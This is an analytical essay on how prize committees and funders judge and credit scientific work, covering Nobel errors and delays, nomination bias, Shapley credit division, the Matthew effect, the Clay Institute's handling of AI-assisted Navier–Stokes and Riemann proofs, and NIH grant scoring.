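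Lichtman considers the error rate small, and a former member of the physics committee told Physics World that there had been "rather few" mistakes. That seems right for false or harmful discoveries. The committees had made 616 individual awards in the three sciences by 2019, so two bad ones would be about 0.3%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because there has been less time for problems with recent prizes to emerge.

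It is harder to say how much of this accuracy comes from waiting. Lichtman's two examples of undeserved science prizes, Fibiger's and Moniz's, date from before the delays grew, which fits the idea that long waits prevent errors. But each man had waited about 14 years, as long as a typical medicine laureate of the 1950s. Controlled trials have also become routine in medicine since then, and that alone might have prevented Moniz's prize.

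### Too late for the prize

Some people miss out on the prize because they die before the committee recognises their work, and the statutes don't allow awards for the work of someone who has died. The crystallographer Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray image helped to reveal the structure of DNA, died in 1958, four years before the prize for that discovery. Peyton Rous published evidence in 1911 that something smaller than a cell, later identified as a virus, caused tumours in chickens, but he didn't win until 1966, when he was 87. Some scientists were still attacking the idea in 1959. In 2011 the immunologist Ralph Steinman died three days before the medicine committee, which hadn't heard of his death, announced his prize. The award stood because the statutes make an exception for a winner who dies before the ceremony.

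Published averages therefore understate the delay. They include only those who survived it.

The delay also makes the prizes less useful to anyone who wants guidance about current research. A funder choosing between neuroscience projects in 2004 could have used an expert opinion on light-sensitive proteins. By 2026, neuroscientists had been using these proteins for years and hardly needed a committee to recommend them. A tiny chance of a prize almost three decades away also gives researchers little financial incentive.

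### The candidates that physicists preferred

A committee can also go wrong by passing over better work, and the opened archives show this. Physics Today's *How Nobel favorites have fared* (2017) compares the winners of the physics prize from 1901 to 1966 with each year's favourite, the candidate named by the most nominators. The favourite won at least a share of the prize in 29 of the 60 years when it was awarded.

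Passing over the favourite was less serious than it looks. The favourite typically appeared on only about a fifth of the ballots, so there was seldom a consensus to ignore, and nearly all the favourites from 1945 onwards eventually won. The cases where the archives show why a strong candidate lost are more troubling.

In 1910 the French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré was on 59 percent of the ballots, the highest share for anyone in the period. The prize went to Johannes van der Waals, who had a single nomination, for research he had done largely in the 1870s. Poincaré died two years later without a prize. The historian Robert Marc Friedman, cited in Physics Today, found that the committee distrusted pure theory. Its most influential member, Svante Arrhenius, also wanted to thwart a rival in the Academy who had started the campaign for Poincaré.

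The same distrust delayed Albert Einstein's prize. When he led the nominations in the early 1920s, the committee asked Allvar Gullstrand, a physicist and eye specialist, to evaluate relativity. Friedman judges that Gullstrand was biased and unable to follow the theory. Lichtman says that Gullstrand wrote in his diary that Einstein "must never receive the Nobel Prize". In 1922 a new member, Carl Wilhelm Oseen, got around this opposition by proposing Einstein for a law about how light knocks electrons out of metal. No prize explicitly rewarded relativity until 2020, according to a former committee member in The Conversation's *I helped select the Nobel laureates in physics*.

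Sometimes the Academy overruled its own experts. In 1912 the committee proposed Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, who had liquefied helium, but the Academy gave the prize to Nils Dalén, a fellow Swede who had automated lighthouses. Dalén received a single nomination in his life. The mistake delayed Kamerlingh Onnes's prize by only a year.

These cases are the best evidence of bias by the judges, because historians can read the judges' reasons instead of inferring them from statistics. They don't show how common the bias was, because historians look hardest at the years when a favourite lost. If most nominators shared a prejudice, the candidates it harmed would not have become favourites in the first place.

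A different problem is that Nobel's will asks for both the "most important discovery" and the greatest benefit to humankind in the preceding year, but doesn't say which should prevail when they conflict. Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had a strong claim to the prize on the basis of benefit. In 1955 a trial involving more than 1.8 million children found it about 90 percent effective against paralytic polio. Lichtman reports that committee members considered the vaccine merely a technical achievement, and he finds Salk's omission inexplicable. But the committee had a case under the discovery criterion, because it had already given the 1954 prize to the three scientists who learned to grow poliovirus in ordinary tissue, which Salk needed to make his vaccine.

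### Who nominates whom?

Bias could also enter through the nominations, before a committee meets. Gallotti and De Domenico (2019), in *Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection*, built a network of almost 12,000 people and 17,000 nominations from the published records for 1901 to 1965. The network covers all five original prizes, including literature and peace.

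They first measured how often people nominated their compatriots, using a quantity called modularity:

$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c b_c\right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the share of all nominations that stay within country $c$, $a_c$ is the share that its people make and $b_c$ is the share that they receive. The product $a_c b_c$ is the share expected to stay within the country if nominators ignored nationality. Modularity for all prizes together was 0.38. With two equally active countries, that would mean 88 percent of nominations stayed within their own country, compared with 50 percent by chance. Modularity was highest in medicine and literature, at 0.44, and lowest in physics, at 0.28.

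Nominators strongly favoured their own countries. Gallotti and De Domenico leave open whether this was patriotism or whether people knew their neighbours' work best. Either way, the finding concerns nominators' choices rather than the committee's, and the preference harms candidates from countries with few nominators even if the committee is fair to everyone on its list.

Politics affected the list too. Nominations from Germany and France fell sharply between 1936 and 1948, while those from Britain and Sweden showed no significant change. Gallotti and De Domenico say that the process excluded German scholars, but their data record only the nominations people made, not the invitations they received. Hitler barred Germans from accepting Nobel Prizes in 1937, so many of those invited may have stopped replying. The data have the same gap for the Soviet bloc. Only 114 nominators were Russian,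 less than a tenth of the number from the United States, Germany or France, and we can't tell how many others the committees invited.

For gender, they compared the 15,668 nominations where they knew the sex of both nominator and nominee to the same nominations after shuffling the sexes at random.

| Nominator and nominee | Actual | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman names woman | 56 | 12 |
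| Woman names man | 173 | 217 |
| Man names woman | 740 | 784 |
| Man names man | 14,699 | 14,655 |

They conclude that men and women favoured their own sex equally. That is misleading, because once the totals are fixed, every row must differ from chance by the same number of nominations, in this case 44. In proportion, women named women almost five times as often as chance predicts, while men named women about 6 percent less often than chance. The women's figure may partly reflect subject matter. If women were more common in the peace and literature prizes, both as nominators and as candidates, they would name each other more often without any preference for women.

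The larger inequality arose before the committees chose the winners. Women were 1.8 percent of nominators and 5.0 percent of nominees, mostly because few women held the posts that led to nominating or being nominated. They were 3.7 percent of laureates. Only 13 women had won by 1965, so the drop from 5.0 to 3.7 percent amounts to four or five people, too few to show whether the committees were biased. Gallotti and De Domenico also cite research showing that the prizes favour men even after allowing for the shortage of women in science. This is more suggestive of bias, but even fair committees would favour men if women had worse laboratories and got less credit for their papers.

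Gallotti and De Domenico found that candidates whom a past laureate nominated in their first year as candidates were about three and a half times as likely to win as others. A candidate without such support needed 2.75 times as many first-year nominations to have the same chance. They infer that committees give laureates' opinions extra weight. Committees may do so, but laureates may also be better at spotting good work, in which case a committee would have favoured many of the same people without knowing who had nominated them. Separating these explanations would require an independent measure of the candidates' quality, or a committee that judged some nominations without knowing who had sent them.

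Gallotti and De Domenico also simulated a prize whose past winners automatically become nominators, as Nobel laureates do. When all the first nominators were men, the winners stayed mostly male for longer than without this rule. Picking younger nominators shortened the effect. In the simulation, though, a candidate's chance of winning depends only on the number of nominations, whereas the real physics committee quite often passed over the nominators' favourite. The model is therefore better evidence about the nomination rule than about the judges.

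### Whose turn is it?

The economics committee appears to spread its prize across the branches of economics. Assar Lindbeck, who chaired it for 15 years, wrote in 1985 that this was its policy. To look for the pattern in the awards, Dolton and Tol assembled 374 plausible candidates from lists of other prizes, highly cited economists and similar sources, and sorted them into 14 fields. They then modelled first which field would win each year and then which person.

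Dolton and Tol's model includes a table of how often each field has followed each other field. The table greatly improves the fit, and they conclude that the prize rotates in a "semi-regular" way. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the table has 196 cells and only 57 year-to-year changes to fill them, and their preferred version uses awards made after the year it is supposed to explain. When they restricted it to past awards, the effect was no longer significant. Lindbeck's own account is better evidence for the rotation.

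If the judges do choose to rotate among fields, winning is partly a matter of timing. An outstanding econometrician may lose to a lesser labour economist because econometrics won last year. This isn't bias against any group, and it has nothing to do with inequality earlier in careers. Rotation may still be sensible, since nobody has a common scale for comparing work in econometrics with work in labour economics. Arne Tiselius, a chemistry laureate who became president of the Nobel Foundation, thought it impossible to define who was best and said that a committee could only look for a particularly worthy candidate.

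Dolton and Tol found no sign that committee members favoured their own fields. Economists had a better chance after one of their students had won, which might reflect lobbying by the student or just good teaching. Only three of the 101 winners were women, the first in 2009, so the model's finding of no gender effect is weak evidence for Dolton and Tol's conclusion that the committee treated men and women alike. The candidate list also includes only people who had already won other honours or many citations, so it would leave out a woman whom the profession had overlooked earlier.

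## Who gets the credit when many people contributed?

The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow at most three people to share a prize. A committee may also split the money equally between two separate pieces of work, and two people may then share one of the halves, so a laureate receives the whole prize, a half, a third or a quarter. The statutes also let the bodies that award the science prizes choose organisations, as the peace committee often has, but they have always chosen individuals.

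Other prizes do without such a limit. In 2015, LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, detected gravitational waves. The Breakthrough Prize, which several technology billionaires fund, gave $3 million for the discovery in 2016. LIGO's three founders shared $1 million, and 1,012 other contributors split $2 million equally, receiving just under $2,000 each. The Nobel committee gave its 2017 physics prize for the same discovery to three people. The Breakthrough jury left out far fewer contributors, but it avoided judging what any of the 1,012 had done by paying them all the same amount.

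### One laureate for IceCube

In 2026 the Nobel Prize in Physics, which up to three people can share, went to one person for the first time since 1992. A former particle theorist points out in *Congratulations to Francis Halzen!* (4gravitons, 2026) that three people share the prize in most years, even if the committee has to combine loosely related achievements.

Many people contributed to Halzen's observatory. The collaboration has 450 scientists from 58 institutions in 14 countries (IceCube, 2026). The detector cost $279 million and was finished in 2010, according to On Wisconsin's *Francis Halzen's Big Idea*.

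The official citation in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) credits Francis Halzen with "decisive contributions" to the observatory and the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space. Xinhua's *Francis Halzen wins 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2026) quotes the Academy's fuller reasons. Halzen realised that physicists could use the ice at the South Pole to track neutrinos, and his "vision and scientific leadership" were fundamental to the project. So the Academy mainly rewarded an idea and decades of leadership.

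Other people contributed to both. Halzen's CV (IceCube, *Francis Halzen*) lists John Learned as co-author of the 1988 proposal. According to *On Wisconsin*, the idea combined existing experiments in deep ocean water with a Russian attempt to detect radio pulses from particle collisions in Antarctic ice. Robert Morse, a colleague at Wisconsin, joined Halzen around 1990 with a few others to make the idea work. Much later, Aya Ishihara's group at Chiba University in Japan found the first two very energetic neutrinos in the data. Claudio Kopper, Naoko Kurahashi Neilson and Nathan Whitehorn then led the search that found 26 more events.

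The committee could have named two more winners, so the limit of three doesn't explain why it left all these people out. It may have thought that nobody else came close to Halzen. Or perhaps a dozen people had roughly equal claims to second place, which would make one winner easier to defend than any particular three. The committee's records are still secret, so outsiders can't tell.

Halzen called the prize a chance to "finally deliver the recognition that this great collaboration deserves". Erin O'Sullivan, the collaboration's spokesperson, called it well deserved, but this is weak evidence because a spokesperson would presumably say so anyway. Serap Tilav, who worked under Halzen in the 1990s, offers a more specific defence in On Wisconsin. Tilav had seen other large collaborations "at war with each other" and attributes IceCube's friendliness to Halzen's style. If Tilav is right, Halzen's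 leadership made hundreds of other people more productive, which a list of authors would not show.

### Choosing three people for optogenetics

The limit did matter for the 2026 medicine prize. The Karolinska Institute, quoted in Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026), credited Hegemann and Nagel with discovering the alga's light-sensitive protein, channelrhodopsin, and Deisseroth with turning it into a switch for nerve cells. In 2005 Deisseroth's team used flashes of blue light to make rat nerve cells fire with millisecond precision.

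Ed Boyden, then a graduate student, was the first author of the 2005 paper. In an opinion piece that Welborn (2026) reposted as *Another Nobel Prize, Another Controversy*, Michael Aaron Cody describes complaints on Twitter that the prize had rewarded a senior collaborator and overlooked the student who did a key experiment. Boyden says he had pursued the idea for years and did the successful experiment in August 2004. Cody adds that nobody has established whether academic hierarchy explains the omission.

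In biology, the first author has usually done most of the laboratory work, and the last author, here Deisseroth, usually heads the laboratory. Boyden's place as first author is therefore good evidence that he did the experiment. It is much weaker evidence about who deserves credit for optogenetics as a whole, which also includes the later work that made the method usable in living animals.

Gero Miesenböck has a different claim to credit, because in 2002 he and his colleagues made nerve cells respond to light using proteins from the eyes of fruit flies. Their system needed several proteins and was slower than channelrhodopsin, which most laboratories later chose. He arguably contributed more to the idea than the laureates did, though they did more to develop the version that people use.

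Other juries had already faced the same choice:

| Prize | Winners for optogenetics |
|---|---|
| Brain Prize, 2013 | Bamberg, Boyden, Deisseroth, Hegemann, Miesenböck, Nagel |
| Breakthrough Prize, 2016 | Boyden, Deisseroth |
| Shaw Prize, 2020 | Hegemann, Miesenböck, Nagel |
| Lasker Award, 2021 | Deisseroth, Hegemann, Oesterhelt |
| Horwitz Prize, 2022 | Deisseroth, Hegemann, Miesenböck |
| Nobel Prize, 2026 | Deisseroth, Hegemann, Nagel |

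No two of the four juries that chose three people chose the same three. Hegemann was the only person all four chose, and none chose Boyden. The juries were well known. According to Wiley Industry News' *Horwitz Prize for foundational work on optogenetics*, 51 of the 108 earlier Horwitz winners later won Nobel Prizes.

The juries probably agreed on most of the facts but differed over where the discovery began and ended. The Lasker jury, for instance, defined the discovery to include light-sensitive proteins from microbes generally, so it counted Dieter Oesterhelt, who had found one in the early 1970s. When a prize is limited to three people, such differences in wording determine who becomes a laureate.

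### Does credit go to people who are already famous?

The complaint about Boyden is familiar. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton named the pattern after a verse in Matthew's gospel. He relied on interviews in which Nobel laureates told his fellow sociologist Harriet Zuckerman that they received too much credit for joint papers. Merton thought famous scientists also received too much credit when they and unknown scientists independently made the same discovery.

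Merton also thought the habit that is unfair to junior authors may help good ideas spread, because scientists can't read everything and a famous name draws their attention to papers they might otherwise miss. When he reprinted the article in 1973, he added that Zuckerman should have been its co-author.

Famous scientists may do better work, so the fact that people cite them more doesn't prove that fame itself brings credit. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang studied papers that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them as investigators, a prestigious and generously funded position. The appointment couldn't have improved these papers because they were already in print. The researchers matched each one with another scientist's paper from the same journal and period that had a similar citation record up to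 the appointment.

Citations to the investigators' old papers rose only by roughly a tenth relative to the matched ones, and only for a short time. The increase was larger for papers whose quality was harder to judge and for scientists who had been less well known. This fits Merton's theory, since reputation should matter most when readers have little other information. But most of these scientists were already eminent, so the study may understate how much fame helps a beginner.

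An experiment with one unpublished finance paper found a much bigger effect. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, wrote the paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known junior researcher. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent it to reviewers with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's name or no name. More than 500 people reviewed it. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw Inoua's. A name can be useful information, but these reviewers could read the whole paper. The two studies don't really conflict, because a referee has to judge a new paper alone, whereas a reader deciding whether to cite an old one can see what others have said about it.

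The best evidence about money comes from a Dutch programme that ranked recent PhDs by reviewers' scores and funded them down to a cut-off. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. Their scores were almost the same, so on average they should have been about equally good, and any large gap that opened between them later would be due to the grant.

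Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners received more because of research they had done with the first grant, so winning itself seems to have been an advantage.

Part of the gap, however, arose because applicants who narrowly missed funding applied less often for later grants. Hiding names from reviewers would not change that, but a funder could tell these applicants how close they came and encourage them to try again.

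### Two rules for dividing credit

Even if every bias were removed, the two piano movers' separate contributions would still add up to more than the job was worth. With three contributors, the choice of rule for dividing credit also affects how they rank.

Suppose a theory and an instrument together produce a discovery worth 12, and neither is worth anything without the other. An analysis of the data adds 6, but only once both exist, so the total is 18.

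One rule removes each contributor in turn and asks how much value disappears:

- Without the theory, nothing is left, so the theory gets 18.
- Without the instrument, nothing is left, so the instrument gets 18.
- Without the analysis, 12 is left, so the analysis gets 6.

These figures add up to 42. Each one correctly measures a contributor's counterfactual impact, so a funder deciding whether to keep the analyst should use the 6. But a sponsor who paid everyone on this basis would spend 42 on work worth 18.

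The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another rule in 1953. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time and credit each with the value added on arrival. Then average over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Theory adds | Instrument adds | Analysis adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, instrument, analysis | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Theory, analysis, instrument | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Instrument, theory, analysis | 12 | 0 | 6 |
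| Instrument, analysis, theory | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis, theory, instrument | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Analysis, instrument, theory | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The averages add up to 18 because each row does. A quick way to check them is to split each part equally among the contributors it required. The first 12 required two, who get 6 each, and the last 6 required all three, who get 2 each.

Shapley's rule divides a fixed sum sensibly, but it can discourage useful work. The analysis adds 6, so it is worth doing if the analyst values the time and effort it takes at 3. But an analyst who expects to receive 2 will not do it. This problem is general. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmstrom proved that a team that shares out exactly what it produces usually can't give every member a full incentive to work.

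A Nobel Prize can't be split 8, 8 and 2. Equal thirds would give the analyst 6, which is 4 too much, while splitting the prize equally between the other two would leave the analyst 2 short. Leaving the analyst out therefore divides the money more accurately, though it is unlikely to feel that way to the analyst, who also misses out on being a laureate.

### Why nobody can fill in the table

The example works because we are told what every possible group of contributors would have produced. Three contributors form seven possible groups, and IceCube's 450 scientists form about 3 × 10^135. In practice, we see the result for only one of those groups. Earlier stages of a project may reveal a few more, such as what the instrument found before anyone did the analysis, but nobody can observe what the instrument would have found without the theory that led to it.

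Someone else might also have done a missing contributor's work. Suppose another theorist would have published the same theory in time. Removing the first theorist then makes no difference, so the theory's share falls from 18 to 0 under the first rule. Under Shapley's rule, the shares for the theory, instrument and analysis change from 8, 8 and 2 to 0, 15 and 3. The shares change under both rules even though everything that actually happened is the same.

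If Boyden and Deisseroth had never published their paper, neuroscientists might still have had the basic method of optogenetics about a year later. In 2016, Anna Vlasits reported in the medical news outlet STAT that Zhuo-Hua Pan, a vision scientist at Wayne State University in Detroit, had used channelrhodopsin in 2004 to make nerve cells from the eye respond to light. Journals rejected his paper, which came out only in 2006. But Pan wanted to treat blindness, and he might not have spread the method through the rest of neuroscience as Deisseroth did. Nobody can check by rerunning neuroscience from 2005 without Deisseroth, though a developer may be able to rerun some AI work with one contributor removed.

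## Is a correct proof enough to win a Millennium Prize?

A prize for solving a mathematical problem should be among the easiest to judge, because a computer can now check every step of a proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, promised $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems. It has named one winner, who refused the money. Between September and November 2026, mathematicians working with AI solved two more of the problems, and computers confirmed the proofs. The institute has not decided whether to pay anyone for them.

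### The 2018 rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept solutions submitted directly to it. Its 2018 *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* requires a solution to appear first in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, though the institute can relax this condition if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. At least two years must then pass while other mathematicians examine the work, and it must win "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". As evidence of acceptance, the institute may consider articles, conferences and awards devoted to the solution. Once these conditions are met, the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine the solution in detail.

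The wait made sense when people had to find the mistakes. Many good mathematicians thought they had proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven problems, and each time someone found a flaw.

Under Rule 8(b), the institute must pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially" on earlier published insights. If so, it may mention the earlier work in the citation or give its author a share of the prize. Under Rule 8(c), the institute may decline to make an award if it cannot settle whether a solution is correct, who deserves the credit or whether an award is appropriate.

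The institute alone interprets the rules. It owes contestants no explanation, and its deliberations normally stay secret for fifty years, like those of the Nobel committees.

### Perelman and Hamilton

A loop of string on the surface of a ball can always shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but on a doughnut it can get stuck around the hole. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether this test also works one dimension up, so that a finite three-dimensional shape without edges must be a distorted version of the three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point.

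In 1982 the American mathematician Richard Hamilton introduced an equation called the Ricci flow, which evens out a shape's curvature much as heat evens out across a metal plate. An irregular shape might then become regular enough to recognise. But parts of some shapes collapsed into singularities, where the equation broke down. This halted progress until Grigoriy Perelman, from St Petersburg, solved the problem in papers he posted online in 2002 and 2003. He showed that only a few kinds of singularity occur, so a mathematician can cut them out and let the flow continue.

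In March 2010 the Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) awarded the prize to Perelman alone, though its announcement described Hamilton as "the driving force" behind the theory of Ricci flow. Perelman refused the money that July. According to CBS News' *Math Guru Perelman*, he told the Interfax news agency that his contribution was no greater than Hamilton's. This may not have been his only reason for refusing. He said the main one was his disagreement with the "organized mathematical community", and he had already turned down other prizes.

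The Moscow Times' *Perelman Rejects $1M Prize* reports Perelman's complaint that the Clay Mathematics Institute ignored Hamilton. That goes too far, because the institute gave Hamilton its annual research award in 2003. But Perelman had a good argument about the Millennium Prize itself. The case for crediting Perelman is that Hamilton's method, Ricci flow, had been public for twenty years and nobody else had got past the singularities. The case for crediting Hamilton is that nobody had another method that worked, so the proof needed both men. Shapley's rule for dividing credit would give them half each, and rule 8(b) would now allow the institute to split the prize that way.

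### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that speeds in the equations become infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had found a blow-up. The agents ran on a model the company had not released. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a computer had checked the result in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs.

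In OpenAI's solution, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official description of the problem allows. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a blow-up with no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Their result is stronger because it doesn't need the force, but OpenAI's came first, and the rules don't specify whether the earlier or the stronger result should count for more.

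The parties disagree about how OpenAI got there. Buckmaster says that the company took up the method after hearing about unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It adds that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

Buckmaster also says OpenAI suggested options that included leaving Alpöge's name off an announcement of the solution, according to the website Coin360. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that he had contacted Alpöge only "to coordinate our releases" and had never asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author of Alpöge's own work.

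Nobody seems to dispute that other people have a claim to credit. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy close to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Buckmaster also credits the underlying research programme to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Rule 8(b) fits these three well, because they published their insights before September. It supports Buckmaster and Alpöge's claim on OpenAI's proof much less, because it covers only published insights and theirs were unpublished. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), imagined the whole prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute can't give it to an AI. That would stretch the rule, which provides for including earlier authors in an award, not for replacing the people who finished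 the proof. It is also unclear whether OpenAI, which listed itself as the paper's author, could win, because the rules open the prize to "any person" without defining whether a company counts as one.

If the institute can't determine who deserves the prize, rule 8(c) lets it keep the money. That gives the main rivals a reason to settle, since each would rather have half of the $1 million than nothing. But someone whose claim is too weak to earn a share loses nothing by prolonging the dispute.

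### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is off by 130. If $N(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the estimate, the hypothesis implies that for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

$$|N(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

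At one million, the right-hand side is about 550. Computers had checked the primes up to very large numbers, but only a proof could cover all of them.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, or about 250,000 pages. Alpöge chose the approach but says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

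Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do that by reading the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The checks answer that objection, but not the association's other complaints that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that AI companies were putting technical validity above clarity and understanding.

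Mathematicians may understand the proof sooner than its 250,000 pages would suggest. Five days after the announcement there was a version with 76,000 lines, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that version too. The shorter code may still be obscure, but a team of specialists could at least read it. Mathematicians have started trying to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

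### What the institute wrote in December

In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute's second statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, is warmer about the Riemann hypothesis, calling the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". It does not question the proof's correctness, but it expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

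The institute does not say there what requires this understanding. It comes closest to linking understanding to the prize money at the end, where it concedes that the rules were written when formal verification was far less developed. It maintains that the principles behind the rules remain valid and that they concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It also says the "unhurried nature" of the process is still valuable.

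The Clay Institute announced no refusal and no new rule, and its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC, "We haven't decided." Some headlines still reported a decision. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) added that the institute would withhold the money until humans understood the proof. Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026) kept closer to the institute's text. Its Swedish headline mentions a demand for human understanding but no money.

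The institute also has no prize to withhold yet, because the two years would not end until November 2028 even if it counted the announcement date as the publication date.

### Is it fair to require understanding?

The institute has a good reason to want more than a correct answer. In its September statement, it said that the problems were not "arbitrary puzzles akin to fiendish crosswords" and that progress on them usually opens up other parts of mathematics. Perelman's proof confirmed Poincaré's conjecture, and geometers also learned from it how singularities form. In 2000 a sponsor could safely treat a proof as a proxy for that kind of insight, because somebody had to understand a proof to write it. Nobody gamed the prize, but AI can now produce a proof that nobody understands, so a proof is weaker evidence of the insight the institute wanted.

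Understanding also matters for credit. Under Rule 8(b), the institute considers whose earlier insights a solution depends on. For Navier–Stokes, the reference list already suggests some names, but nobody can fully answer this for a proof of 17 million lines until someone works out which ideas make it succeed. So the institute would need people to understand the proof even if it cared only about correctness and fair attribution.

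On the other hand, the institute set out to reward the solution of a problem, and Alpöge and Claude have solved it. In 2010 it said its purposes were to record difficult problems, show the public that mathematics still had unsolved problems, encourage work on the deepest questions and recognise historic achievements. Deepening human understanding was not on that list, though the institute may have thought it too obvious to mention. The 2018 rules do not use the word "understanding" either.

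A correct proof also has value before anyone understands it. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge and Claude's proof covers the form that the test needs, so the guarantee now holds, however hard the proof is to follow.

The acceptance requirement is also vague. Most number theorists may soon accept the Riemann hypothesis as proved because they trust Lean, which would seem to satisfy the 2018 rules. Under the December statement, acceptance is supposed to come from understanding, which is a harder test. Understanding could mean that five specialists can explain the main ideas, or that a graduate student can learn them from a textbook. A contestant cannot ask which is meant, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the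 Millennium Prize Problems* excludes further guidance.

The institute's position is easier to defend than that of the Board of Longitude, which told Harrison about extra conditions after his watch had passed its trial. Anyone working on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 could have read that a prize required two years' scrutiny and general acceptance, so it is fair for the institute to wait until 2028 or later. It would be much harder to defend refusing the prize then because too few people understood a proof that everyone accepted, unless the institute had said well in advance what counts as understanding.

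The rules also offer nothing to people who later explain a proof, since Rule 8(b) covers only insights that came before the solution. Several mathematicians spent years writing out Perelman's compressed arguments in full, and none of them had a claim to the million dollars. If the institute now values understanding as much as correctness, it could give one award for the proof and another for the first account of it that other mathematicians can use.

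## Can grant reviewers tell in advance which research will matter?

Grant reviewers have to judge a plan, while Nobel committees and the Clay Mathematics Institute can wait until the work is finished. Reviewers also seldom learn what unfunded plans would have produced. Much of the evidence on how well they judge plans comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

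*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes how an NIH panel works. Three members read each application closely and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The panel drops the half of the applications with the worst average scores and discusses the rest. After the discussion, the three reviewers announce their final scores, and the other members vote privately, normally within the range of those scores. The final score is the average of all the members' scores, multiplied by ten. For example, if the reviewers give 2, 3 and 4, and five other members vote 3 and two vote 2, the average is 2.8 and the application scores 28.

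NIH then ranks the application against others from the same panel, which gives it a percentile (again, lower is better). NIH generally funds applications in this order until the money runs out (Danielle Li and Leila Agha 2015, in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). In 2013 the money covered 14 percent of applications, so a few points could decide whether a laboratory got years of funding.

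### Do reviewers agree?

Pier and colleagues recruited 42 experienced reviewers, divided them into four panels and gave them applications from a pool of 25 that scientists had really sent to NIH. These are the final scores of three applications that went to all four panels, under invented names:

| Application | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | 20.0 | 29.1 | 50.0 | Dropped without discussion |
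| Foster | 42.0 | 38.2 | 29.2 | 45.0 |
| Henry | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 32.5 |

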